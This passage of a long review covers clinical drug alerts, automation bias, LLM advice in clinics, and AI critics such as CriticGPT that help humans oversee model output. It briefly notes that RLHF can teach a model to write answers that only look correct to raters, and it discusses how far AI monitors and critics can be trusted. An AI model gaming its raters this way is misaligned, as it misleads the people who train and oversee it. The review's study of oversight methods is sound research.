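*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a University of Pennsylvania trial of a hard-to-override software alert about the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, Brian Strom called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so the alert was about as well founded as such alerts get.

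Pharmacists already phoned any doctor who ordered warfarin and the antibiotic together, but some doctors went ahead anyway. In August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, to this usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the order. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Anyone ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by indicating in the alert window that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

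The main measure was whether the clinician refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the hard-stop group refrained after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). Those in the control group did so on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when the same alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

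Each month, the researchers also looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed. They found four in the hard-stop group. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient didn't get it when they needed it to prevent an infection. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The same board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group, because it seemed so obvious that the alert would work.

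Only four patients had a needed treatment delayed or left out, but that was about one in 13 of the 52 affected by the hard stop. Nobody knows whether this harm outweighed the benefit, because the researchers didn't measure how many bleeds the hard stop prevented. The trial's main measure couldn't reveal the harm, because giving up on a necessary antibiotic counted as the desired response. The designers knew that some patients needed both drugs but deliberately made the exception inconvenient to use. After the trial, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs at the university's hospitals, sometimes for good reasons.

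Most alerts have better results. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides Strom's trial, the review mentions one worrying case, in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

### Information instead of a remedy

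Van der Sijs and colleagues had already opposed hard stops in 2006, arguing that software can't take over a doctor's responsibility for treatment. They also opposed letting doctors accept an alternative with one click, because the alternative would have to specify the right drug, dose and frequency for that patient. They suggested showing facts that help the doctor decide, such as normal doses and recent blood levels. Supporters of proposing alternatives, all from one research centre, argued that suggesting one changes prescribing more than only discouraging an order. Both sides may be right, because a persuasive remedy can increase both good and bad changes to prescriptions.

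Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, tested an alert that proposed no remedy. About 1,700 doctors in India who worked alone in their clinics took part, and 473 of them received the alert for a month in 2022. When one of these 473 prescribed two drugs with a major interaction, the first drug's ingredient turned light red on the screen and a line at the bottom named the interacting pair. The doctor could carry on without clicking anything.

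The alert reduced the number of these drug pairs by 8.6%. Prescriptions from which doctors hadn't removed a drug also contained fewer of these pairs, which suggests that the doctors had learned to avoid some combinations. Doctors saw as many patients as before, and patients didn't return more often.

This effect is much smaller than that of the hard stop, though the two studies cover very different patients and ranges of drugs. Shao and colleagues count every interacting pair as an error, even though they accept that a few are justified, so their result can't show how many of the changes were right for the patient. However, a doctor with a good reason to prescribe both drugs could do so without delay.

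### Wrong and missing alerts

Hospitals rarely know exactly which drug orders are wrong, but researchers can plant known errors in an experiment. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in their last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine invented patients, choosing from a list of drugs for each. Each list included one drug that would seriously endanger the patient. The students worked with no alerts, with correct alerts, or with incorrect alerts that flagged a safe drug and missed the dangerous one.

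| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students' d′ for detecting dangerous drugs was about 1.5 without alerts, 3.0 with correct alerts and −1.1 with incorrect ones. The negative value means that, with incorrect alerts, they were more likely to leave out the safe drug than the dangerous one. They had a standard drug reference one click away, and the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

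False alerts did far more damage here than false marks did in the mammography experiments. One likely reason is that the alert described a specific problem and proposed removing the drug, while students had to enter a reason to keep it. The students also had little prescribing experience, and the researchers had described the alerts as highly accurate. A hospital doctor who has dismissed thousands of poor alerts would probably follow fewer false ones, but might also dismiss more true ones.

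The effect of a missing alert is less certain, because every list without the right alert also had a wrong one. Some students may have dealt with the flagged drug and assumed they had found the problem. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the missing alert alone.

### Severity levels and fewer alerts

Many hospitals rank alerts by severity so that doctors will notice the important ones. The results in van der Sijs's review are mixed. At one hospital, doctors overrode 27% of high-level overdose alerts and 53% of low-level ones, but for interaction alerts the rates were closer, at 85% and 93%. In the Boston primary care study, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium-level ones and 85% of low-level ones. There was no standard for what counted as high-level, so the hospitals' figures aren't directly comparable. A severity level also usually describes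 how dangerous a drug combination is in general, and the danger to a particular patient may be different.

Another approach is to turn off alerts that doctors nearly always override. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs) found this hard to do safely for a whole hospital, because doctors differ in what they know about drugs and departments differ in how they monitor patients. For example, an alert that recommends a blood test is redundant where staff run that test every day, but it may be needed elsewhere.

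A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units avoided some of this difficulty by choosing alerts for a single kind of ward. The units switched at different times to software that warned only of interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. The number of high-risk combinations that patients received fell by 12%. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* adds that staff monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid a combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. However, four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer alerts.

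### Machine learning and language models

Newer systems use machine learning to choose which orders to flag. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes one at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older, rule-based system. The new alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescribing. The last two figures probably compare rates per alert. If so, the new system produced only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts in total and a twelfth as many changes. The new system may still be an improvement if it catches more dangerous errors, but the ratios don't show whether it does.

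A filter trained on doctors' responses to alerts can learn their mistakes, just as the models trained on developers' responses to code warnings can learn developers' mistakes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes a system that instead looks for evidence that the patient has already taken the drug safely. Such evidence is a reason to suppress an allergy alert regardless of how doctors usually respond to it.

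*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks orders for drugs that prevent blood clots and alerts pharmacists to problems. It combines rules with a model trained on pharmacists' past interventions. At the first of three Korean hospitals, it flagged 88 of 466 orders. All 88 alerts were technically correct, and pharmacists judged 78 relevant and 76 useful, but only 12 required them to intervene. An override rate would count the 76 alerts that required no intervention as failures, though most of them had prompted a worthwhile check. At the second hospital, pharmacists found only 82 of 310 alerts useful. The machine learning doesn't reduce the number of alerts from the rules, because any order that breaks a rule gets the highest risk score.

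Language models can review a patient's whole record and propose a remedy for each problem. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave the records of 277 English patients to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A clinician then judged the results in stages:

- The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and 12 of the 71 who had none.
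- It identified every problem correctly, with no false ones, for 121 of the 206.
- It proposed a fully correct remedy for 71 of those 121, a partly correct one for 46 and a wrong one for four.

The model was therefore completely right about only 34% of the patients who had a problem, despite a hit rate of 100%. One patient was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, with a common type of painkiller. The model recognised the interaction but recommended withholding the methotrexate. The clinician objected that this could cause a serious illness to return and said the right step was to ask a specialist. In another case, the model identified a problem with amitriptyline but recommended stopping it immediately instead of reducing the dose gradually.

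These results may overstate the model's performance, because a single clinician judged its output after seeing it. The model also wasn't very consistent. When it had found no problem for a patient, it reached the same conclusion in only 63% of repeat runs. On the other hand, the best current models are much stronger, and this one had no access to doctors' free-text notes, which might have explained some of the prescriptions.

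The clinician judged that 92% of the model's failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. In the most dangerous failure, the model recommended stopping verapamil at once without accounting for the fact that the patient was taking it to control their heart rate.

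## AI advice on diagnosis and treatment

An AI system that advises on a patient's care can supply all three parts of a finding by pointing to a symptom or test result, naming the illness behind it, and recommending a treatment. Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, offer an older, simpler kind of advice by printing a computer's diagnosis with the tracing. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues reported that wrong readings from such software made hospital residents less accurate than they were with no computer reading.

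The diagnosis in an ECG reading often implies a treatment, even though the reading doesn't name one. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders, which doctors often treat with drugs that prevent blood clots. The software was wrong about 89 patients (9%). Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anti-clotting drugs they shouldn't have had.

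The software's 9% error rate would have met Google's limit for code warnings, yet doctors missed two in five of the errors. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* distrusted software readings of heart tracings, and some had learned in training to ignore them. One recalled a printout that showed a heart attack when they could find no sign of one on the tracing. But a doctor who distrusts the software in general can still accept a particular reading, especially if the last ten were right.

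### Showing where the AI looked

Doctors who can see which part of an image led an AI to its diagnosis might notice when the AI had a bad reason for it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each participant saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the likely cause. Participants were right 73.0% of the time on the two cases that came without AI.

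Some participants also saw highlights on the chest X-ray showing what the AI had relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, and the highlights revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a biased model's highlights might point to low bone density in a patient over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

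Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with highlights. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Adding highlights to the biased model recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

A clinician can benefit from a bad highlight only by recognising that the region is irrelevant and concluding that the diagnosis has no support. Radiologists may be better at this. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with help from an AI. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on images with and without a lesion) was 83.8% for those who saw the AI's highlights and 79.1% for those who didn't. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from images without a lesion, where accuracy must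 have been about 77% with highlights and 68% without. It seems the radiologists used the highlights to dismiss false alarms. This fits the small mammography experiment in which a heatmap roughly halved automation bias.

Highlights can also make doctors check less. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. They looked at each image first, then saw the AI's diagnosis with one of two kinds of explanation. A "local" explanation drew boxes around the regions that supported the diagnosis, and a "global" one showed a typical X-ray of the same illness for comparison. The researchers set the advice so that each physician saw six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones.

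| | Local (boxes) | Global (typical example) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes clearly improved accuracy when the AI's advice was right, but when it was wrong, the difference in accuracy between the two explanations could be due to chance. The researchers also measured "simple trust", or how quickly physicians aligned their diagnoses with the AI's. Boxes raised it about equally for right and wrong advice, so the physicians were probably checking less in both cases.

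Even so, the boxes were worth having. Taken at face value, they raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, so they would raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. The bigger problem is that physicians did badly with wrong advice under either type of explanation. On the same measures used for Eladawy's programmers, physicians with boxes had a d′ of about 0.7 and a criterion of −1.1, so they leaned about as heavily towards accepting advice but were somewhat worse at telling good from bad. This estimate includes some errors that physicians would have made without the advice, since nobody recorded their diagnoses before the advice appeared. For example, only 64% identified a rib fracture in one image even with right advice and boxes.

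A language model can also explain its diagnosis in words. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), Spitzer and colleagues tested several formats for these explanations with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The result for lists is a little surprising, because a list mentions alternatives. Perhaps radiologists could check the steps against the image but had only conclusions to go on when they saw a list.

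### AI Consult in Kenya

These experiments all stopped at the diagnosis. AI Consult, a tool in the Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, also comments on treatment. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

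- Green appears as a tick and means no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before going on. They can still leave everything as it was.

Penda had to adjust the threshold and timing of its alerts. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common for busy officers to fix, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It also considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Facebook had found a similar problem with warnings that reached programmers too late.

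*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half of the 106 clinicians to have the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. From March on, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (about 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it), and treatment errors were 13% less common (about 49%, compared with 57%). OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the absolute rates are rough, but this shouldn't have favoured either group.

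At first, officers mostly ignored the red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which could be chance. Penda tracked the share of visits in which at least one section was still red at its last check, and ran the tool silently for the other clinicians for comparison. The share began at 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then coached the officers, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told officers how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without. Officers also learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of visits with a red result on the first check of any section fell from 45% to 35%.

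This measure has the same weakness as an override rate, because it counts any change that satisfies the model as an improvement. The colours did at least track the doctors' ratings:

| Final colour for that section | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

By the doctors' ratings, a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. The colour gave no indication of whether the choice of tests was right, since about 30% of visits had errors there whatever the colour. Penda added the tick because officers kept waiting in case an alert was coming. But it may reassure them too much, since readers of mammograms were reassured even by a missing mark, and a tick is a more explicit all-clear.

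Sometimes officers only needed to know where to look. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that a yellow flag prompted her to check an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She thinks she would have missed it without the flag.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomised trial of the tool, conducted between April and July 2025 with 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better when officers had the tool.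 Because few treatments failed in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The researchers also had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified for 716 alerts. Officers had ignored only 232, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some or all of the advice, probably most often only part of it. Partial compliance could mean accepting the diagnosis but rejecting the treatment, or adopting half of a treatment plan, so the figures can't show whether officers were separating good parts of the advice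 from bad ones.

### Auditing every decision in a hospital stay

Neither Penda study rated the AI's treatment advice separately from its diagnoses. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rated the two separately. They replayed 300 cases and rated everything an AI would have advised along the way. The cases were 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a US hospital, and 108 short written cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark.

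The researchers divided each case into checkpoints, usually one for each day with new results. At each checkpoint, they gave the AI only the evidence available by then, without the real doctors' thoughts or actions. The AI had to choose tests and treatments and decide whether the patient should stay in hospital. At the last checkpoint, it also gave a final diagnosis.

Raters scored each decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and separately for whether it was clinically acceptable. A pointless test, for example, may be unacceptable but harmless. A language model scored every decision. Three people with clinical backgrounds also scored each decision in a sample of 300 complete replays, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The table uses the human scores and covers only replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

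| Cases | At least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm | At least one clinically unacceptable earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the one leading proprietary model in the audit, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital cases, but 35.2% of those replays included a potentially harmful decision. Google's Gemma-3-27B got more final diagnoses right than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger share of its correct diagnoses followed a potentially harmful decision. The most common type of failure was leaving out an urgent action, at 42%, compared with 15% for settling on a diagnosis too early.

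The table's percentages are higher than the rate of bad decisions at any one stage, because a single bad decision is enough for a whole stay to count. At each stage of the Chinese hospital cases, between 23% and 29% of decisions were potentially harmful. The harm is hypothetical because nobody acted on the advice. Clinicians also disagree about which errors are potentially harmful, and ten raters who scored the same 50 errors agreed only slightly more often than chance. The language model was a poor substitute for the human raters because it applied the label far too readily, rating 50% of all decisions potentially harmful, compared with their 23.5%.

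Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when an overseer objects. They stopped 150 replays at the AI's first serious error and continued each one in several ways. In one version, they told the AI only that they rejected the decision and that it should reconsider, which located the error without explaining what was wrong or how to fix it. In another, they explained the problem, gave the right action and explained why it was right.

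| Outcome | Rejection only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Error resolved at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Defensible recovery | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated potential harm within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

In a defensible recovery, the AI resolved the error and its next decision was at least defensible, with nothing potentially harmful in it. The full correction did far better on this measure. Xia's developers did well when given only a location, but they could run the program and watch it fail, while the AI could only reread the patient's record.

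The increase in new harm is less certain than the other differences, but probably real. The corrections were seldom wrong when the overseer gave them, but Chen and colleagues suspect that they went out of date, because the AI kept following them after new test results had changed the clinical picture. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a full correction and 13% after a bare rejection. Over two checkpoints, only 39.6% of the full corrections led to a recovery with no new potential harm.

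### When the diagnosis is right and the treatment is wrong

Confirming an AI's diagnosis gives a doctor some reason to trust its treatment, but less than it seems to. An AI that misunderstood the case would probably have got both wrong, but one that understood it can still propose the wrong treatment. In Normand's study of English patients' medications, the model's remedy was fully correct for only 59% of the patients whose problems it had identified perfectly. If a hypothetical AI gets 80% of diagnoses right, and its treatment is right 60% of the time after a right diagnosis and 10% of the time after a wrong one, then half of its treatments are right overall. Once a doctor confirms the diagnosis, the chance that the treatment is right rises to 60%, so a doctor who then accepts it without checking will be wrong 40% of the time.

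The remaining wrong treatments are also hard to spot. Many suit the illness and are wrong only because of something about the patient, such as another drug they take or poor kidney function. If the error is a missing urgent action, as it often was in Chen's audit, the reviewer sees no wrong advice to object to.

On the other hand, a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis can look up the standard treatment and compare it with the AI's advice. A wrong diagnosis with a matching treatment might be more convincing, because the two parts agree. None of these studies settles the question. A direct test would show doctors the same wrong treatment with a right diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis or none, and count how many prescribe it.

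The closest evidence comes from an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024. The tool's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 115 visits (7.8%) it included something potentially harmful. Officers at least partly followed the potentially harmful advice in 67 of those visits (58%), but they followed only 22% of the beneficial advice.

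The gap between 58% and 22% may largely reflect officers' reluctance to change their own decisions, rather than bad advice being more persuasive when it comes from a tool that is usually right. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan.

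## OpenAI's CriticGPT and later AI critics

AI developers also rely on human judgments of AI output to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare a model's answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters miss a bug, the training rewards the buggy answer, and the model may learn to write answers that only look right.

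A critic is a model that reads an answer and points out its flaws to the rater. It helps only if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one unaided. This is often true, though Parnin and Orso's students mostly failed to recognise a bug even after clicking on the faulty line.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested an early OpenAI critic on summaries of stories and articles. Raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, and they listed about 50% more when they saw up to eight critiques from the model than when they worked alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. Raters found 45% of these planted flaws with the critiques and 27% without.

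To check whether raters were simply accepting whatever the critic wrote, the people who had planted the flaws judged whether the other flaws raters listed were valid. They approved 71% of those listed with the critic's help and 73% of those listed without it. Precision was almost the same, but raters listed more flaws with help. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

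### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI built a critic for computer code called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. The model is long out of date, but McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, explain in detail how they trained it:

1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT and inserted subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also tried to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which kept out the obvious ones.
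2. The critic wrote several critiques of each altered answer. A critique quoted passages from the answer and commented on the problem in each.
3. Contractors compared four critiques at a time. They rated whether each one pointed out the inserted bug, missed other severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and then gave an overall rating.
4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that scored well.

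The inserted bugs made the critiques easier to rate, because a contractor who already knows what is wrong can tell whether a critique has found it. On ordinary answers, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such answers did much worse.

After training, the researchers added a search procedure that controls how many passages a critique flags. It forces the critic to start a quotation, generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

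reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one candidate critique has two quoted passages and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has four passages and a score of 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With a modifier of 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. The modifier is how far the reward-model score can drop for each extra passage before the longer critique loses. A higher value catches more bugs and lets in more invented ones, much as a laxer criterion does. McAleese and colleagues usually used a setting that gave about four passages per critique. They didn't know which setting would be best for training, because testing this would have required a separate set of ratings for each one.

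OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes CriticGPT's critique of a function that ChatGPT wrote. The function was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the line containing this check and warned that an attacker could get around it with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another place on the disk). It recommended Python's "commonpath" function or "a more robust method".

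The location and diagnosis are right, but the remedy solves only half the problem. The commonpath function compares whole folder names, so it would reject a file in "/safedir-old". But neither commonpath nor the rest of the code resolves symbolic links, so a link inside "/safedir" could still lead to a forbidden file. A programmer who made this change and tested it with a similarly named folder would see the test pass.

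### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when reviewing the same code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. ChatGPT, with a suitable prompt but no training as a critic, also caught more than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the programming libraries involved.

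CriticGPT's advantage may come partly from a lower threshold for reporting problems, because it also reported many more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs than the contractors did, though fewer than ChatGPT.

The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than contractors working alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. CriticGPT seems to have found most of the bugs in these teams, while the contractors mainly removed false reports.

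Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing where each one came from. The table shows their preferences on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself.

| Comparison | First one preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The gap is probably smaller for ChatGPT's own bugs because the researchers used only those that a rater had already caught, which were easier for people to find. OpenAI's announcement says that people with CriticGPT "outperform" those without it 60% of the time. But that figure measures whose critique another contractor preferred, and a rater could write a better critique without judging the code more accurately.

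Two other experiments come closer to measuring judgement. In one, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a substantially lower rating in only 6% of cases. The critic helped to pick out answers worth a second look. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the gap doesn't show how much the critiques improved anyone's judgement. Some raters may also have believed an invented problem, which OpenAI acknowledges can happen.

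The other experiment had a known right answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, without running the code. Critiques didn't significantly help. The researchers had generated a great many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but only one critique for each, so they suspect that the critic had too little computing power. If so, a developer who wants to check strong models will need to use a lot of computing power on critics as well.

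The study did not measure whether a comment still helped if it quoted the right passage but explained the problem wrongly. The rating form had no category for such comments. It had raters record whether the critique pointed out the inserted bug and whether it contained an invented one. The contractors also didn't rate the suggested repairs separately. All the code was short, and the researchers didn't investigate bugs spread across many lines, for which there may be no single right passage to quote.

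### Right places with wrong explanations

Later researchers have scored location and explanation separately. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used AI critics to check the work of AI agents, step by step, on customer service and data analysis tasks. Three experienced data scientists reviewed 1,131 steps that the critics had flagged. They judged 555 flags completely right, 287 wrong, and 289 in the right place but with an incorrect or inadequate explanation. So even when a critic flagged a real error, its explanation was faulty about a third of the time.

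The study used two open models as critics and ran one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, with both a low and a high amount of reasoning.

| Critic | Flags | Right place | Right place and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

More reasoning mostly helped GPT-OSS-120B avoid false flags. Its explanations improved less, from 59% to 69% correct among flags in the right place. With high reasoning, it was about as precise as Qwen3 but found two thirds more real errors. The data scientists reviewed only flagged steps, so the number of errors that every critic missed is unknown.

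An overseer may have trouble noticing what is wrong with one of the 289 poor explanations. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *FindTheFlaws*. They assembled problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with long solutions in which experts had marked or described the errors. They tested whether AI models could tell sound solutions from flawed ones and whether they could name the error. Some models were much better at the first task than the second. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling which solutions were flawed, but worse at identifying what was wrong with them.

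The hardest test used written arguments about whether a program was correct. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified the error 77% of the time, compared with 60% for human experts. Other arguments reached the right verdict but misidentified what was wrong with the program. Readers who agree with a verdict have less reason to check the reasoning behind it. The best model found the error in only 40% of these arguments, and the experts in 26%.

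These percentages are probably too low, because the experts often disagreed about what the error was, and another AI model decided whether each answer matched the expert's description. The AI models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. The gap between the two kinds of argument is probably too large to come from the grading alone, and it appears for people as well as models.

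Some developers now test a critique by what happens when a model acts on it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model criticises a stronger one's answers. The stronger model then revises its answer, and the developers keep the critique for training only if the revised answer is correct. Because a strong model can reach the right answer despite a vague or irrelevant critique, the critique must also pass a check for relevance and usefulness. The method addresses the question that the CriticGPT study left open, but the critique is used by a model instead of a person, and the method works only for problems where the right answer is known.

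The same question arises when people write the critiques. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts had to write what was wrong or missing in AI-written video descriptions and how to fix it, and a model then rewrote the descriptions. Models trained on these critiques did better when the critiques were accurate, complete and constructive, so leaving out a correct remedy makes a critique less useful.

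### An image critic whose edits nobody checks

*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when software carries out a critic's remedy without human review. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, made 2,212 pictures from short prompts that specified objects and their number, colours and positions. A critic based on Qwen3-VL-8B compared each picture with its prompt and either accepted it, sent it for review or wrote an instruction for an image editor. An automatic detector checked whether the pictures matched their prompts before and after editing.

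The critic accepted 88.9% of the 888 correct pictures and only 12.4% of the 1,324 faulty ones. If both editing and sending for review count as flagging, its d′ is about 2.4, so it was good at telling faulty pictures from correct ones. But it named the right error and object in only 39.4% of the faulty pictures, partly because it sent another 34.9% for review without proposing an edit. When it did propose an edit to a faulty picture, it had the right error and object about three quarters of the time.

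The critic sometimes proposed the opposite of what a picture needed. Among pictures where the detector found too few objects, the critic asked the editor to remove objects 84 times and to add them 33 times. The detector sometimes undercounts, so a few of the instructions to remove objects may have been right. The critic also proposed edits to 65 correct pictures, and the editor made 23 of them incorrect.

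To separate the critic's errors from the editor's, Agarwal and colleagues also gave the editor correct instructions derived from the detector's results. They compared these with a general instruction to make the picture match the prompt, which they used for every picture.

| Instructions | Faulty pictures repaired | Correct pictures broken |
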